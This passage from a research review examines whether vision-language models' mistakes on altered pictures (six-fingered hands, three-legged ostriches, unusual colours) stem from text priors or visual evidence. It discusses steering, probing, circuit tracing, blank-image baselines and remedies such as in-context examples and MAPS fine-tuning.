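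The researchers summarize this as a shift from the prior to the picture, but that describes LLaVA-NeXT better than the other two models. For the "most" questions with altered pictures, they counted how often the less probable of the two answers later became the more probable one. For color, this happened in 58% of cases in LLaVA-NeXT, 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro. In Janus-Pro, the changes went toward the usual color slightly more often than away from it.

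To control which answer wins, they used the difference between the two questions. For each altered picture, they recorded the hidden state at the last word of the "this" question and of the "most" question, and averaged the difference over all *D* pictures:

$$S^l = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(h^l_{i,\text{this}} - h^l_{i,\text{most}}\right)$$

Adding *S*<sup>l</sup> to the hidden state at a few neighboring layers should make the model rely more on the picture, and subtracting it should make the model rely more on general knowledge. The researchers steered the model only on questions it had first answered wrongly, so the table gives the share of those answers that changed.

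| Model | Color, toward the picture | Color, toward the usual answer | Size, toward the picture | Size, toward the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 89.9% | 57.2% | 66.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.6% | 56.8% | 85.5% | 52.4% |
| Janus-Pro | 94.0% | 46.3% | 71.4% | 45.2% |
| Average | 92.5% | 53.4% | 74.6% | 41.7% |

For color, steering toward the picture worked best at about layers 16 to 21. In LLaVA-NeXT, it also raised the share of attention on the picture by up to 40 points, compared with 13 points when the researchers only changed "most" to "this" in the question.

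Steering can shift the models between relying on the picture and relying on general knowledge, but it doesn't show where that knowledge came from. Although Golovanevsky and colleagues define priors as linguistic associations, a model that had learned from photographs that strawberries are red could respond to the same steering.

### A count that the model doesn't use

Zhou, Zhang and Wang found the opposite order when they studied counting in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026). They used 197 pairs of pictures from VLMBias, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. A version of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion weights was right about 138 of the normal pictures and 6 of the altered ones.

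At each layer, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict the count from the hidden state. For 50% of the altered pictures where the model had answered with the usual number, a classifier at some middle layer gave the true count a probability above one half before later layers settled on the usual number. The figure was 62% for the version with 7 billion weights. So the correct count was often present in the middle layers but didn't determine the answer.

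The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Early decoding finds only information already in a form the model can output, while a trained classifier can find information that never reaches the output. The results also differed by task: the model's answer usually matched the picture for color, but matched the typical number for counts. In both studies, the final answer was the one that dominated the last layers.

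Zhou and colleagues also tested which layers affect the answer by copying hidden states from the model's run on the altered picture into its run on the normal picture. States from the early and middle layers had little effect. The effect more than tripled at layer 27 of 36, in the step where the model gathers information from other tokens.

Even the final state changed the answer very little. On average, it raised the log-odds of the altered count over the usual one by 0.30, which multiplies the odds by about 1.35. If the model gives "two" legs 20 times the probability of "three" for a normal ostrich, an extra leg with this average effect would lower that ratio to about 15.

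### A hand with six fingers

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, traced a single mistake in much more detail. They gave Gemma 3 4B a picture of a six-fingered hand and the words "The number of fingers in the image is", and the model continued with "5". The tracing worked roughly as follows:

1. The researchers replaced part of each layer with a substitute that they had trained to produce nearly the same output from a large set of features, with only 48 active at a time.
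2. They worked out what a feature stands for by checking which pictures and texts activated it most strongly.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The contribution is the feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection.
4. They grouped similar features by hand, which left a simplified diagram called a circuit.

The circuit led from the picture, through features for the look of a hand and for the number five, to the answer "5". A visual feature seemed to drive this circuit, rather than the meaning of the word "hand". The researchers found no feature for six or for six objects, and the model rated "6" no higher than unrelated digits such as "7" or "1". Features for the number two were also active, perhaps because hands come in pairs.

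The image explanation predicts this path. But the language model is the part that connects the look of a hand with "five", and it had learned from a great deal of text about hands and fingers. The model could have learned to recognize a hand from images and learned the number of fingers from text.

The tracing also doesn't show why the sixth finger had no effect. The image encoder may not have passed it on clearly, or the later layers may have ignored it. Yang and colleagues suspect the encoder, because they found features for groups of three objects in an arithmetic problem, so the model can represent a count. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that later layers are often the cause, at least in Qwen.

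We can't tell how common this path is from one example of a hand in one model. The researchers tested another circuit by switching off its features for Mars's appearance and switching on those for Earth's, and the output changed to match Earth. They don't describe a similar test for the hand.

### Leather jackets and a gray rectangle

If text is to blame for a mistake, the model should lean toward the same answer when the picture contains no information. Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, tested this with ordinary photographs and questions such as "Is the jacket leather?" They used three small models and 10,791 cases in which the right answer was no. Each model answered once with the photograph and once with a plain gray image, and the researchers recorded how far it leaned toward yes:

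$$\delta_{\text{photo}} = \log\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{photo})}{P(\text{no} \mid \text{photo})}, \qquad \delta_{\text{gray}} = \log\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{gray})}{P(\text{no} \mid \text{gray})}$$

They call δ<sub>photo</sub> the visual signal and δ<sub>gray</sub> the language prior. Across individual cases, the visual signal correlated with wrong "yes" answers at 0.76 to 0.84, and the language prior at only 0.07 to 0.18. They conclude that the visual signal explains these mistakes better than the language prior does.

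The comparison is biased against the prior, because δ<sub>photo</sub> is positive exactly when the model answers yes. Like the posterior odds in the lioness calculation, δ<sub>photo</sub> combines the prior with the evidence from the photograph, so it was bound to predict the answer well. The difference δ<sub>photo</sub> − δ<sub>gray</sub> would better measure what the photograph contributed. Another of their results has the same problem. In 278 cases the model leaned toward yes with the gray image and no with the photograph, and it made no mistakes. That was guaranteed, because leaning toward no with the photograph means answering no, which was the correct answer.

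The weak correlation for the prior is more informative. A model's answer when given a gray image barely helped predict whether it would be wrong about a particular photograph.

Color was a partial exception. Across 49 color words, the models made more mistakes with words for which they already leaned toward yes when shown the gray image (a correlation of 0.42). For materials, the correlation was 0.03. With some materials, such as rubber, the models often wrongly answered yes even though they leaned toward no with the gray image, so a text prior, at least as measured here, can't have caused those mistakes.

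Subtracting a multiple of δ<sub>gray</sub> from δ<sub>photo</sub> before deciding between yes and no reduced wrong yes answers about color by 12 to 17 points. Part of the reduction came from the models answering yes less often in general. The published figures imply that Qwen2.5-VL's share of correct answers when the color was present fell from about 84% to 72%. For materials, the subtraction changed nothing in two of the three models.

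These photographs were also unlikely to reveal the influence of a text prior. Jackets come in many materials, so nobody strongly expects a jacket to be leather, and the photographs weren't chosen to show exceptions. The test is better evidence about everyday mistakes than about mistakes on exceptions, such as attributing a mane to a lioness.

### Whether a blank image measures what text contributes

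Replacing an image with a blank one can have a very different effect from removing it. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) reports tests in which models made driving decisions from pictures of a road. When a gray rectangle replaced the road, a small model called SmolVLM made the same decision 90% of the time. With no image, it did so only 10% of the time. A much larger Qwen model did so about 40% of the time in both cases.

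*Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) calls removing the image the cleanest way to measure a language prior. But one model in the study, a version of Molmo, returned nothing without an image, so the researchers gave it a gray one.

The choice of blank image may matter too. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) reports that a black image and a white image produce meaningfully different hidden states. This may not affect the answers much, since Zhang and colleagues found that gray, black, white and random-noise images gave closely matching priors in all three of their models. In two of the models, leaving out the image also gave results similar to those from a gray image.

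Removing the image creates its own problem because models may answer as if they had one. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that they often describe an imaginary picture that would fit their answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) finds signs that models answer without an image in two different ways, either behaving as if they had one or relying on patterns in text.

Even a perfect blank would have two weaknesses. First, a model asked whether the jacket in a gray rectangle is leather can reasonably answer no because there is no jacket, which would make the text prior look weaker than it is. Second, a blank can't trigger an expectation that depends on recognizing something. If asked "How many legs does this animal have?" without a picture, a model might well answer "four", while a picture of an ostrich would make it expect two.

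A model shown a blank image can still use what it learned from earlier pictures. If training photographs taught it that strawberries are red, it can answer "red" when shown a gray rectangle. So the test measures what the model expects without visual evidence, and text is only one possible source of that expectation.

### When the no-picture answer does predict the mistake

The no-picture answer is much more useful when the photographs contradict a strong expectation. *Seeing is Believing* introduces ViSiP-Bench, a benchmark of 4,500 multiple-choice questions about scenes that are rare but possible. One picture shows a boy who has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114, and the question asks what he wrote. The researchers used real photographs from the web where they could find them and generated the other pictures.

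Each model first answers without a picture. The researchers exclude the questions it gets right this way and measure how often it keeps its original answer when shown the picture. Qwen3-VL 8B kept its original answer in 42.7% of cases, gave the right answer in 51.3%, and chose one of the other two options in 6%. About 88% of its mistakes therefore repeated the answer it had given without a picture, compared with the third expected by chance. GPT-5.5 kept its original answer in 26.0% of cases, which accounted for about 87% of its mistakes.

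This problem mostly improves with scale in the researchers' own figures, although they write that it doesn't. InternVL3.5 kept the answer it gave without a picture 52% of the time with 2 billion weights and 30% with 38 billion, and the rate fell similarly in the other model families.

These results show that mistakes about unusual scenes come mostly from what the model already expects. They can't show whether those expectations come from text or from images, for the same reason that a test with a blank image can't.

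### Changing the words

Changing the words while keeping the picture tests the influence of text more directly, though it only tests the words in the prompt. The results so far conflict. In VLMBias, writing a brand's name above a picture lowered accuracy, but Alzahrani and colleagues found that replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, used sentences with a missing word. One picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball on a beach, and the sentence is "Some women are playing ___ on the beach." A model that relies on the text is likely to fill in "volleyball". The researchers measured the pull of the text with the score

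$$p_{\text{ling}} = \frac{P(\text{text-only guess})}{P(\text{text-only guess}) + P(\text{right word})}$$

where both probabilities come from the model without the picture. If it gives "volleyball" 0.60 and "soccer" 0.02, the score is 0.60 / 0.62, or 0.97.

They also asked the models separate questions about the picture, such as whether the women were playing soccer. Even when a model answered all of these correctly, it filled in the wrong word slightly more often if the score was 0.99 or above. The difference was between 2 and 8 points in the five models.

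The researchers then reworded sentences to weaken the influence of the text while keeping the description of the picture the same. For example, a woman "holding up" a mushroom to a girl became a woman "holding" it "in front of" her. They made 100 such pairs for each model and found that the rewording could change the word the model filled in. Fang and colleagues say that the examples show that this can happen but not how often, and that text may not be the only cause.

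Text also has an unusually large influence when the task is to fill in a missing word, because this closely resembles what a language model does in training. A question about a parrot's legs gives the model far less text to continue, which may be why the name made so little difference there.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Two remedies from October 2026 are meant to weaken the expectation without suppressing it directly. The first changes only the prompt. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* describes an experiment in which a Princeton team showed models other pictures with the correct answers before asking the real question. A model might see a five-legged dog labeled "5" and a two-legged parrot labeled "2", then have to count the legs of a three-legged peacock.

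The questions were about legs, the colors of animals, the shapes of traffic signs, and the directions objects face and their positions. The main test used 650 typical pictures and 510 altered ones. Where possible, the examples included equal numbers of typical and altered pictures and of each answer, so that a model couldn't improve just by learning which answer was most common. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the number of examples went from 0 to 16.

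| Model | Altered pictures | Typical pictures | Altered pictures, counting only | Typical pictures, counting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | +15.1 | −1.6 | +32.6 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | +27.2 | +2.9 | +29.4 | −6.3 |

The gains on altered pictures suggest that the models could already do much of the visual processing but had relied on their expectations instead. Other models with around 30 billion weights also improved, by 10 to 30 points on typical and altered pictures combined. Versions of Qwen3-VL with 4 and 8 billion weights gained less. Shuffling the answers in the examples made little difference to small models, so they probably made little use of what the examples showed.

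Accuracy on typical pictures stayed about the same overall, but counting got worse. A model that recalls how many legs a dog has will always be right about a normal dog, but it can miscount if the examples lead it to count instead. The examples also helped less with animals that had four or five legs, and they didn't reliably help models count 8 to 16 plain shapes, for which there is no usual number to recall.

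The team also tested what triggers the expectation. They found the pieces of a picture that the model represents as something like "peacock", and blocked the model from using them when it produced its answer. Without any examples, this raised counting accuracy by 14 points for Qwen3-VL 32B and 18 points for Gemma 4 31B. Blocking the same number of other pieces, chosen at random, helped less. This suggests that recognizing the animal in the picture is enough to bring up the usual answer.

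Examples require no training, but each one adds a picture to the prompt. Thirty-two examples take up a lot of the input space, use more memory and slow down the answer.

### Training on sentences about exceptions

The other remedy, MAPS, changes the model itself. It also comes from *Seeing is Believing*, and it comes closer than any of the other experiments to testing the effect of text, because the training material consists of sentences:

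1. Claude Opus 4.7, another AI model, writes a question with ten possible answers for each of many common expectations, such as that water flows downward.
2. The researchers select the expectations for which the model they want to improve gives a single answer a probability above 0.90.
3. For each of these, Claude writes 20 true sentences about rare cases that go against the expectation.
4. The researchers train the model briefly on these sentences.

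The table compares MAPS with other methods, all applied to Qwen3-VL 8B. It gives scores on MMStar, a general test of image understanding, only for the methods that involve training.

| Method | Keeps its no-picture answer | Correct on ViSiP-Bench | Correct on MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 42.7% | 51.3% | 70.9% |
| Tell the model to focus on the picture | 40.6% | 53.0% | |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning | 47.7% | 43.1% | |
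| Subtract the scores for a distorted picture | 39.2% | 55.5% | |
| Penalize answers based on an empty picture | 32.1% | 61.9% | 56.2% |
| Train a preference for answers based on the picture (NaPO) | 37.1% | 57.3% | 66.5% |
| MAPS | 35.1% | 59.0% | 69.3% |

Penalizing answers based on an empty picture worked best on the benchmark, but it badly damaged the model's general abilities. MAPS achieved most of that gain with much less damage. It also raised accuracy by 4 to 8 points in six other models.

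MAPS is good evidence that text affects what models report about pictures, since training on sentences should have made little difference if the models' expectations had nothing to do with text. It doesn't prove that text caused the original mistakes, because new sentences could weaken an expectation the model had learned from photographs.

Claude helped write both the sentences and the benchmark's scenarios, so the sentences might also have given away answers. The researchers instructed Claude to keep the two separate. If the sentences had simply taught the model the unusual answers, it should have started giving them without a picture. But the number of questions it answered correctly without a picture rose only from 147 to 154, out of 4,500.

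That small rise also suggests that the model still expects objects to have their typical features. Its scores on four general tests, which mostly use ordinary pictures and problems, changed by less than 2 points. But unlike the Princeton team, the researchers didn't test typical and exceptional pictures of the same things. The sentences could have made the model slightly more likely to overlook a male lion's mane, and a general test might not reveal it.
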